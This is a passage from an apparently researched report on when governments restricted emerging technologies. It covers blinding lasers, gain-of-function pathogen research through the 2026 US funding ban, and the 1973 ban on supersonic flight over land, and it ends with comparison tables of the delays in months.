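Human Rights Watch interviewed many people closely involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very little military value. Long-range guided weapons could already do most of what a laser could do in a large battle. The operator needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator often cannot tell whether it has hit anyone. To blind a sniper through a telescopic sight, the laser must line up almost exactly with the sight. The United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing by 1995 without fully fielding a single system. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people.

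Some of the armed forces disagreed. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS weapons for up to $100,000 each, and military studies had described laser weapons as a way to make troops much more effective. The Marine Corps had its own formal requirement for one. These plans suggest that the weapons had some use, but they do not show that commanders thought them essential.

The protocol's legal force cannot explain the most important cancellation, because the Army stopped the LCMS programme eight days before the conference adopted the text and almost three years before it became binding. The exemption for optical equipment might have allowed the weapon anyway. But the negotiations did matter. A Pentagon spokesman said the programme was cancelled because Perry wanted the United States to take the lead in renouncing such weapons. By 1996 there were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87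 from the market, although China had no obligation to stop producing it.

Rich countries had a further reason to want a treaty, because their soldiers relied heavily on binoculars, rangefinders and gunsights, which would make them especially vulnerable to blinding lasers. The Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could make it too dangerous for marines to use these devices or even to look towards the enemy. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep the weapons to themselves for at most twenty or thirty years. An army that saw some value in blinding lasers could therefore still prefer to go without them, but only if it expected others to do the same, and a treaty made that expectation more reasonable.

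Governments could probably agree to the ban mainly because blinding lasers had only modest value. The ban also required them to give up little, since every laser that armies relied on remained legal. Before the conference, nearly every government that had spoken publicly about laser weapons, including those of the United States and Britain, denied developing any intended mainly to blind people permanently. The protocol and the disgrace attached to blinding may have discouraged governments from trying to develop such weapons again.

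## Gain-of-function research was restricted after its results were known

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. No government had restricted such experiments beforehand. Flu researchers paused similar work about four months after the first announcement, and the US government stopped funding it in 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents.

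Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is routine, such as adapting flu viruses so that vaccine makers can mass-produce them. In arguments about safety, the term usually means altering a germ so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new species, which is roughly the definition in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Most of the dispute concerns a narrower class of experiments that scientists expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause more severe illness. US guidance from 2017 defined such a pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

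### Early alarms, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The next year a group in New York State announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the flu virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

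Journals published all three results, and no government or scientific body halted this kind of work. The United States added new ways to review it. A committee of the National Academies listed types of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board reviewed the research on the 1918 influenza virus before publication and supported releasing it. It could only give advice, and nobody had to consult it before starting an experiment.

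### The bird flu studies of 2011

In separate NIH-funded projects, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. Each group made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The results suggested that H5N1 might evolve to spread among people, which some virologists had doubted. They did not establish that either modified virus would spread among people, or how many it would kill.

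Fouchier described his work at a conference in September 2011. In December the NSABB asked both groups and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The request had no legal force, but the journals held the papers back while the argument continued. Herzog and Parson report that Dutch regulators also tried at first to limit publication by insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, but then granted him one.

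Leaving out the details proved impractical because health officials and scientists in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see them, and nobody had a system for sending them to those people alone. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication. At the end of March, the NSABB examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Both papers appeared that year.

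### Results that nobody can recall

Once a journal has published a method, nobody can take it back from the people who have read or copied it. A government can order a laboratory to destroy a virus, but a reader can try to repeat the work elsewhere, perhaps with worse precautions or with the intention of doing harm. The NSABB's request could have protected only the details of the H5N1 work, because scientists had known since the September conference, before publication, that a transmissible version was possible. Knowing this could be enough to persuade someone that an attempt was worthwhile.

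Repeating the experiments still takes training, equipment and a virus to start from, so not everyone who reads the papers can do it. But repeating them tends to get easier as techniques improve, and the papers remain available.

People who feared a pandemic could regard the 2011 studies as a proxy demonstration, because no person was infected, but for people who thought such a virus too dangerous to exist at all, they were the full demonstration. The difference matters less here than it does for cloning, because even the proxy was hazardous. A virus made to test whether a pandemic is possible might start one if it escaped, whereas Dolly could not harm anyone.

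To be fully effective, a restriction therefore has to stop the experiment before it begins, or at least stop the paper before it circulates. NIH had paid for both bird flu studies and could have asked about the risks when it reviewed the proposals, and later American rules have concentrated on that stage. But early review might not have stopped the mousepox researchers, because they did not expect their result.

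### The researchers' own pause

In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a sixty-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and their precautions, and for governments to review their policies. In March they extended the pause indefinitely. They ended it on 23 January 2013 for countries that had approved guidelines for the research. The United States did not yet have such guidelines, and Herzog and Parson note that a risk assessment NIH had called for was still unfinished.

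The pause delayed new results for a year but did not affect the two original studies, which were finished before it began and published in full while it was in force.

The pause also failed to end the controversy. The scientists who called for a moratorium on recombinant DNA in 1974 were themselves unsure whether the work was safe, but Herzog and Parson conclude from the flu researchers' statements that these researchers thought the main problem was unfounded public fear, and hoped to calm it while keeping control of the rules. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained in *Nature* that many of the flu researchers had used the year for "an academic exercise of self-justification". Only one meeting during the pause included a wider range of people, and there a former president of the Royal Society said that resuming the work was probably more dangerous than not resuming it.

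The US government responded to the studies by requiring more review. In March 2012 it told its agencies to check the research they funded on fifteen dangerous germs and toxins for seven types of worrying experiment. A second policy, in September 2014, gave universities similar duties, but neither policy stopped any category of research.

### The funding pause of 2014

The accidents that prompted the halt did not involve gain-of-function experiments. Three became public in the summer of 2014. Government staff in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax, another laboratory there had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 that March, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. These ordinary mistakes made it harder to believe that good laboratories would always contain a more dangerous virus. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function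 Research Projects* (2014) gives the "recent series of laboratory biosafety incidents" as the reason for the pause.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would not provide new funding for certain work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory route. The government stopped work under existing contracts, but it only asked researchers with existing grants and privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily.

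Sources differ on how much research the pause affected. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* reports at least 18 grants or contracts at 14 institutions, while Herzog and Parson refer to about two dozen experiments. NIH later put the total at 21 projects and exempted 10 of them.

Some of the exemptions addressed early complaints that officials had stopped the wrong work. MERS was then spreading in the Middle East, and researchers still had no small animal in which to study it. Matthew Frieman, who studied the disease at the University of Maryland, called it "potentially the worst time for this type of pause" in GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said her stop order covered projects that tracked flu viruses already in circulation.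 The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that viruses mutate constantly, so it was hard to say how much deliberate change would count as making one more dangerous. Officials planned to settle this with each researcher separately.

According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the government intended to spend one year deciding on a permanent policy. The decision took more than three years. Consultants wrote a long assessment of risks and benefits in 2016, and the NSABB advised that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

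### Are the experiments worth the risk?

When the U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause, it also described benefits of the research. Such studies can help scientists judge which animal viruses might cause a pandemic, and can guide preparations and the development of drugs and vaccines. For example, if researchers know which changes help bird flu spread, they can look for those changes in samples from poultry. Supporters add that viruses already undergo the same kinds of changes in nature, where there are no safety precautions.

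Critics reply that a virus can probably become transmissible in many ways, so the changes found in a laboratory may be a poor guide to the next outbreak. They also think safer methods, such as studying weakened viruses or single proteins, could answer most of the same questions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic, estimated the danger with Alison Galvani in 2014. They put the chance that someone in a high-security laboratory catches the germ under study at about 0.2% a year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is then 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Most such infections would probably not spread, but one might start a pandemic that killed millions.

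Fouchier accounted for the extra precautions in his own laboratory and estimated a far lower risk. Estimates this far apart are not much help to a regulator. Herzog and Parson suspect that both sides trust such calculations too much, because the figures tend to omit factors that are hard to quantify, such as careless management and deliberate misuse.

The case for the research is stronger for some projects than others. Scientists need an animal that can catch MERS before they can test treatments in it, and adapting the virus to mice does not obviously make it more dangerous to people. Making H5N1 spread between mammals is much more hazardous, and its benefit depends on health officials collecting enough samples from poultry and acting on what they find.

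### From review back to suspension

In 2017, the US government replaced the pause with rules requiring a health department panel to review proposals expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The rules exempted surveillance and vaccine production. The panel examined only a handful of proposals in its first years. It approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the government was again willing to fund the kind of research that had caused alarm in 2011.

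The COVID-19 pandemic increased pressure for stricter rules. Some people suspected that scientists had engineered the virus, while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal source, and the dispute made laboratory safety a prominent political issue. In 2023 the NSABB recommended broader oversight, and in May 2024 the government issued a policy that combined the rules on potential pandemic pathogens with those on other research that people could misuse. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

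On 5 May 2025, the day before that deadline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place, and gave officials 120 days to write one. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order's list of worrying outcomes resembled those in earlier policies. Those policies had required review, whereas the order suspended funding.

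NIH began to carry out the order two days later, and in June told researchers to identify any projects that might be affected. It paused forty projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can usually treat, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a germ. The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

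| Measure | Date | Trigger | Scope | Time after Fouchier's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause | January 2012 | Bird flu studies | H5N1 transmission experiments by those who joined | 4 months |
| US review policy | March 2012 | Bird flu studies | Review of federally funded work on fifteen germs and toxins | 6 months |
| US funding pause | October 2014 | Laboratory accidents | Certain work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | 3 years 1 month |
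| US review framework | December 2017 | End of the funding pause | Review of proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens | 6 years 3 months |
| Combined US policy | May 2024 | Criticism of earlier rules after COVID-19 | Broader review, due to start in May 2025 | 12 years 8 months |
| Executive Order 14292 | May 2025 | COVID-19 dispute and change of government | Suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" work | 13 years 8 months |
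| US funding ban | July 2026 | The executive order | Seven outcomes, in any germ or toxin | 14 years 10 months |

### The rules in December 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

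- making a germ or toxin more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules)
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating a germ that has died out or been eradicated

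The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farmers. These consequences include an "information hazard", so officials can refuse to fund an experiment because of what others might learn from it. But according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so the ban still depends on the kind of judgement about risks and benefits that earlier review panels had to make.

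Scientists whose work might produce one of the seven outcomes need approval from a new independent review body, which must be satisfied that the work won't do so. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to produce one of them, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that fails to report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

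Even some people who wanted tighter regulation dislike the wording. Lipsitch told 虎嗅网 that the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

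The 2025 suspension remains in effect until agencies issue guidance and set up the review body. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of federal notices with entries as late as 16 November, still described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. So as of early December 2026, federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition, and borderline projects apparently still have no way to apply. NIH has also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from 1976, with broader biosafety rules.

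### Work outside the funding rules

All the American restrictions since 2014 have worked mainly through federal funding, so they bind the people who receive it. A company or a wealthy donor can pay for an experiment that NIH would refuse to fund. Separate federal regulations on listed dangerous germs also apply to private laboratories, but they do not ban gain-of-function research outright. According to the 2026 policy, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such work in the United States.

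The policy has some influence over privately funded research at universities. An institution that receives federal money for life-science research must check all its research in that field, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects to its main federal funder each year. Most American research universities depend on this money and would be reluctant to risk losing it. The policy only recommends similar checks for institutions without federal funds, but ignoring this recommendation may count against a later application for federal money.

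American rules have even less reach abroad. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, published its own experiments on the transmission of bird flu between mammals, and the US funding pause of 2014 did not apply to laboratories like that one. The 2026 policy cuts off federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern". This prevents the United States from paying for a dangerous experiment there, but also removes any safety conditions that came with the money. Before funding a laboratory in any other country, agencies must check that it meets American standards.

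The ban also does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a new virus, unless it involves one of the foreign countries or organisations on the government's list. Anyone who wants federal money to make the virus must go through the new review. Officials cannot withdraw published methods and genetic sequences, so they are also trying to control the materials. By July 2027, researchers with NIH money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy.

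## Civil supersonic flight was restricted after public tests and before regular service

In March 1973 the United States prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory. By then military jets had been startling American towns for more than twenty years. In 1964 the government had also tested the public's tolerance by flying jets over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed almost every day for six months. Two supersonic airliners had flown by 1973, the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, but no airline had begun supersonic service.

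### What causes a sonic boom

A moving aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbances spread at the speed of sound, about 760 miles per hour at sea level and less in the cold air where jets cruise. An aircraft flying faster than this (above Mach 1) outruns the disturbances, which pile up into shock waves, or sudden jumps in pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that different parts of the aircraft produce separate shock waves. These usually merge into two on the way down, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack or a thunder-like bang.

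An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not only at the moment it passes the speed of sound. Its shock waves trail behind it in a cone, like the wake of a boat. As the cone sweeps over the ground, everyone in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole route hears the boom once.

Engineers usually measure a boom by its overpressure, the amount by which it briefly raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 1.5 psf raises it by less than a tenth of one per cent. The boom startles people because the pressure rises in only a few thousandths of a second. A boom with the same overpressure sounds softer if the pressure rises more slowly.

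### Military booms and the Oklahoma City tests

The Air Force pilot Chuck Yeager made the first supersonic flight in October 1947, over the California desert. In 1950 people near Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio heard explosions that turned out to be sonic booms. Complaints multiplied as more military aircraft became able to fly faster than sound, and the Air Force began to receive damage claims.

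A supersonic airliner would be a greater nuisance than a fighter because it would fly the same route several times a day. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic transport, or SST. The FAA ran the programme, so it needed to find out how many sonic booms the public would tolerate.

The FAA chose Oklahoma City for its sonic boom tests. One in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing. Slate (2014) reports that the agency did not ask the city's elected officials or residents, although the Chamber of Commerce celebrated the choice with a dinner. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week.

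Borsky (1965) reports in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* that jets in the tests made about eight supersonic passes a day along a fixed track from February to July 1964. They flew in the morning and early afternoon and produced 1,253 booms in all. The FAA planned booms of 1.5 psf for most of the period and 2.0 psf near the end, but the weather and practical problems kept the averages lower. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented the interviews as a general survey about living in the area so that people would not exaggerate or hide their feelings about the booms.

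| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the track | More than a little annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | 16% | Over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 23% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 22% | 73% |

Borsky emphasised that an overwhelming majority thought they could learn to live with the booms. But about a quarter thought they could not, and the test was lenient in several ways. There were no booms at night, the booms were weaker than planned, and three-quarters of residents recognised how much the local economy depended on aviation. Annoyance also grew over the six months. Borsky attributed this mainly to the stronger booms, but the FAA had raised the intensity gradually, so the test could not separate the effect of stronger booms from that of growing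 weariness.

People's beliefs strongly affected whether they accepted the booms. Among residents who thought that the SST was essential to the country and that local booms were unavoidable and harmless, 92% could still accept the booms at the end, compared with 57% of those with the opposite views. More than 40% of all residents believed that booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage in the test houses they had fitted with instruments.

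Fewer than 5% of residents contacted the FAA, partly because 70% did not know where to complain. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Sonic Boom* (2024) reports 15,116 formal complaints and 4,629 damage claims. Gizmodo Australia gives similar figures for the government's shorter tests over St. Louis and Chicago.

| City | Booms | Complaints | Damage claims | Complaints per boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
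| St. Louis, 1961–62 | 150 | About 5,000 | 1,624 | 33 |
| Oklahoma City, 1964 | 1,253 | 15,116 | 4,629 | 12 |
| Chicago, 1965 | 49 | 7,116 | 2,964 | 145 |

Far more people lived under the flight paths in Chicago, so the rates are not directly comparable. But they give some reason to think that Oklahoma City's residents were more patient than those of an average city would have been.

### Why Congress stopped paying for an American airliner

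At the end of 1966, the FAA chose Boeing to build the airframe. Boeing planned an aircraft that would cruise at Mach 2.7, or 1,786 miles per hour. That speed would heat its skin to about 500 degrees Fahrenheit, which required titanium. President Johnson approved the construction of prototypes in April 1967. The Tu-144 flew first, on 31 December 1968, and Concorde followed on 2 March 1969. In March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, Congress refused further funding, with the Senate voting 51 to 46.

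Cost was probably the most direct reason. Taxpayers were paying for most of the development, about a billion dollars by then, and critics doubted that airlines would buy enough aircraft to repay it. Noise made the finances worse. In April 1970 the FAA had proposed to ban civil sonic booms over the United States, which would leave the SST with few profitable routes except over oceans. A senator who did not care about noise could therefore still vote against the aircraft because noise would reduce its sales.

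Opponents had also organised well. The physicist William Shurcliff directed the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom and compiled a source book of evidence against the SST. *The Tyranny of Noise* quotes a complaint that the tests had not considered the effect of booms on infants, sleeping children or hospital patients. This was a fair criticism of the Oklahoma City tests, which took place only by day.

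Concern about the ozone layer entered the debate late, when the campaign against the SST was already several years old. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that water vapour from a fleet of SSTs might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. His warning may have changed some votes in a close contest. In August, five months after the vote, the chemist Harold Johnston published a stronger argument about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

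Withdrawing a subsidy is not a restriction in the sense used for the other technologies. Boeing could legally have continued with its own money but had no prospect of earning it back.

### The rule of 1973

In July 1968, before either airliner had flown, Congress gave the FAA the power to regulate sonic booms. The agency's final rule, published on 28 March 1973, barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation, which was available mainly for research and testing.

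The FAA said in 1973 that its rule was meant to protect people from sonic booms, not to prohibit supersonic speed as such. But researchers could not identify an acceptable boom level, and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited to enforce one. In 2026, the agency attributed the prohibition to "significant public backlash" against the tests of the 1960s and 1970s.

| Event | Date | Time from the event to the rule |
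|---|---|---|
| Yeager's supersonic flight | October 1947 | 25 years 5 months |
| Start of the Oklahoma City tests | February 1964 | 9 years 1 month |
| First flight of the Tu-144 | December 1968 | 4 years 3 months |
| First flight of Concorde | March 1969 | 4 years |
| End of US funding for the SST | March 1971 | 2 years |
| First passenger service by Concorde | January 1976 | Minus 2 years 10 months |

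Yeager's flight, in a rocket plane over a desert, was only a proxy demonstration, because people feared regular booms from airliners. The Oklahoma City tests came much closer, using military jets to reproduce both the noise and the regular schedule of airliner flights. Concorde and the Tu-144 then demonstrated the airliner itself. If the early damage claims against the Air Force count as harm, the first harm came after Yeager's flight but before the other demonstrations. The rule came after the harm and all the demonstrations but before routine use.

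Concorde entered service on 21 January 1976 and flew below the speed of sound over land. Its booms still reached the American coast from aircraft out at sea, because the upper atmosphere can bend shock waves back down to the ground far from the flight path. In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to aircraft outside the country if they were flying to or from American airports and their booms reached shore. Only British Airways and Air France operated Concorde regularly, and they retired it in 2003.

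### A nuisance that people could judge for themselves

Sonic booms rattled windows, woke people up and sometimes cracked plaster, but they stopped when the flights stopped, and nobody expected them to start an epidemic or alter future generations. The government could therefore expose a whole city to booms and ask people how they felt, which would be unthinkable with a virus altered to spread more easily. Residents could also judge for themselves whether the noise was tolerable, so expert disagreement mattered less than it did for recombinant DNA.

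The timing also made restriction easier. By 1973 people knew the main effect of supersonic airliners, but no airline or passenger depended on them yet, so regulators largely avoided the Collingridge dilemma. The flights would have benefited a small number of travellers, while millions of people along the routes would have heard the booms. American manufacturers had little stake left in the matter after Congress cancelled their aircraft.

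The rule was also narrower than most of the other restrictions. Companies could design, build and sell supersonic aircraft, and airlines could fly them at full speed over the ocean. The rule covered only civil aircraft, so military pilots could still make sonic booms over land.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the prohibition and replace it with a noise standard (Executive Order 14304). According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the order aims to make the United States the world leader in supersonic flight.

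Four months earlier, the American company Boom Supersonic had shown with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, that a civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 without an audible boom on the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, relies on sound travelling faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends a descending shock wave upwards. If the aircraft is high enough and flies only a little faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground, and people below hear at most a low rumble. The maximum speed that avoids a boom depends on the temperature and wind along the route, so an airline would need good forecasts and precise control. Its aircraft would also have to fly far more slowly over land than Concorde, which cruised at about Mach 2.

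NASA is trying to soften the boom instead. Its X-59 has a very long nose and is shaped to keep the shock waves from merging, so people should hear a quiet thump. The aircraft first flew on 28 October 2025, after the executive order. It reached about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026, according to Xinhua's *NASA's X-59 aircraft completes first supersonic flight* (2026). It reached its target speed and altitude a week later, according to Cameron's *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (2026). NASA planned to measure the sound next and then study how communities react to it, which would be a gentler version of the Oklahoma City tests.

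The FAA published its proposed rule on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens (2026). The rule would let airlines fly at supersonic speed over land if no boom above 0.11 psf reached the ground. That limit is about a tenth of the average boom in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. An operator would have to show the FAA that it could stay within the limit, but would not then need permission for each route.

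The proposal would not be enough for airline service to start, because the FAA has yet to set noise limits for new supersonic aircraft at take-off and landing. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the agency said it would propose another rule later in the year. The executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027. As of early December 2026, the FAA had apparently not issued a final rule to replace the 1973 prohibition, which applies until it does. Congress was also considering a bill on supersonic flight in the summer of 2026.

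### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

The 1973 rule applied regardless of how loud an aircraft was. A manufacturer that halved or eliminated its aircraft's boom still could not sell the aircraft for supersonic routes across the United States. In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argued that the FAA should replace the prohibition with a modest noise standard, which would let companies profit from quieter designs.

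In 1973 a speed limit had practical advantages over a noise limit. A pilot can read the aircraft's speed from an instrument, whereas the strength of a boom on the ground varies with the weather and takes microphones to measure. But the rule made it harder to find out what a better limit would be. Regulators wanted to know how much noise people would accept from a quiet supersonic aircraft, and companies had little reason to build one until regulators had set a noise limit. NASA did much of the research instead, some of which Benson (2013) recounts in *Quieting the Boom*.

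The FAA had issued only four special authorisations by mid-2026, the first of them in 2003. Paperwork is unlikely to be the main reason for the low number, since the agency estimates that an application costs about $111,000, which is trivial for a company developing an airliner. The lack of a market over land was probably a much greater deterrent. The FAA proposed new noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and 2020, but these covered take-off and landing and would have left the speed limit in place.

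The prohibition cannot fully explain why no one built a quieter supersonic airliner, or any successor to Concorde. Routes across the Atlantic and Pacific remained open throughout, but no manufacturer built a new aircraft for them. Supersonic airliners burn a lot of fuel, carry few passengers and have loud engines, and Concorde had sold badly. Permission to fly at supersonic speed over the United States would have enlarged the market, but perhaps not enough to justify a new aircraft.

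By 2016, part of the technical case for the rule no longer held. NASA researchers published measurements that year showing that Mach cutoff could keep booms off the ground, so preventing booms no longer required banning every supersonic flight. The FAA had foreseen this possibility in 1973, but it kept the speed limit for nine years after the NASA results, until a president ordered it to act in 2025. The delay did little harm if nobody was ready to offer such flights, though the ban gave companies one reason not to prepare them.

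The other part of the case still holds. The FAA does not yet know what level of boom the public would tolerate, and it chose its proposed limit of 0.11 psf because that is roughly the pressure that reaches the ground when Mach cutoff works. Aerospace America points out that the limit applies to pressure, not loudness or annoyance. A designer can make a boom sound softer by slowing the rise in pressure without bringing the peak below 0.11 psf, but the FAA says its proposal would not permit such flights. The interim rule could therefore favour Mach cutoff over the kind of design NASA is testing, much as the speed limit gave no advantage to quiet aircraft.

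The FAA could correct this once the X-59 has provided data on how people respond. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish its own standard for quieter booms until 2031. The 1973 rule had no expiry date, but the executive order requires the FAA's final standard to include a process for reviewing it periodically as noise-reduction technology improves.

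## The six cases compared by date

Germany outlawed human cloning six years before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, while the United States banned airliners from flying faster than sound only after two supersonic airliners had flown. The table below dates each stage for all six technologies. Where a technology had several proxy demonstrations, the table gives the date of a prominent one. A restriction counts as binding if a law or a treaty in force backs it, or if violators lose public funding.

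| Technology | Proxy demonstration | Full demonstration | First restriction | First binding restriction | Routine use | First harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | March 1973, published that November | None confirmed | July 1974, scientists' letter | June 1976, NIH guidelines | After 1977 | None documented |
| Human cloning | February 1997, Dolly | None confirmed | December 1990, German law | December 1990 | Not reached | None |
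| Heritable genome editing | April 2015, edited embryos | October 2018, announced in November | December 1990, German law | December 1990 | Not reached | Not established |
| Blinding lasers | By 1991, prototypes | None confirmed | September 1995, US policy | July 1998, protocol in force | Not reached | 1991, but possibly from rangefinders |
| Gain-of-function research | September 2011, flu results | Disputed | January 2012, researchers' pause | October 2014, US funding pause | Not reached | None generally accepted |
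| Civil supersonic flight | February 1964, Oklahoma City tests | December 1968, Tu-144 | March 1973, FAA rule | March 1973 | January 1976 | 1950s, damage claims |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Britain's embryology Act is a month older than the German law, but lawyers disputed until 2003 whether the British Act covered cloning. The table omits the American review policy of March 2012 because it did not stop any category of flu research. Routine use of recombinant DNA is hard to date because laboratories were regularly joining genes before any company sold a product made that way.

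### The lags in months

The lag in months is twelve times the difference in years plus the difference in month numbers. The paper on gene splicing appeared in November 1973 and the scientists' letter in July 1974, so the lag is 12 × 1 + (7 − 11) = 8 months. Because the formula uses only years and months, the roughly ten days between Dolly's announcement and President Clinton's funding order count as one month.

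| From | To | Sum | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing paper, November 1973 | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | 12 × 1 + (7 − 11) | 8 |
| Gene-splicing paper, November 1973 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 12 × 3 + (6 − 11) | 31 |
| Dolly's publication, February 1997 | US funding order, March 1997 | 12 × 0 + (3 − 2) | 1 |
| Dolly's publication, February 1997 | German law, December 1990 | 12 × (−7) + (12 − 2) | −74 |
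| Edited embryos, April 2015 | US budget clause, December 2015 | 12 × 0 + (12 − 4) | 8 |
| He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | Chinese criminal law, December 2020 | 12 × 2 + (12 − 11) | 25 |
| He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | German law, December 1990 | 12 × (−28) + (12 − 11) | −335 |
| US laser production contract, August 1995 | Protocol adopted, October 1995 | 12 × 0 + (10 − 8) | 2 |
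| Flu results, September 2011 | Researchers' pause, January 2012 | 12 × 1 + (1 − 9) | 4 |
| Flu results, September 2011 | US funding pause, October 2014 | 12 × 3 + (10 − 9) | 37 |
| Oklahoma City tests, February 1964 | FAA rule, March 1973 | 12 × 9 + (3 − 2) | 109 |
| Tu-144's first flight, December 1968 | FAA rule, March 1973 | 12 × 5 + (3 − 12) | 51 |
| Concorde's first passenger service, January 1976 | FAA rule, March 1973 | 12 × (−3) + (3 − 1) | −34 |

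Scientists paused their own work in two of the cases, both times within eight months, and binding restrictions took about two and a half to three years. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a government can sometimes act within days, as Clinton did with his order.

The lag can also be longer than a government's reaction time, because a later event may have prompted the restriction. The American funding pause came 37 months after the flu results but only a few months after the laboratory accidents that prompted it. Britain's emergency law on cloning came 58 months after Dolly's publication but 19 days after the court judgment that made ministers think they needed it.

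### How the choice of stage changes the answer

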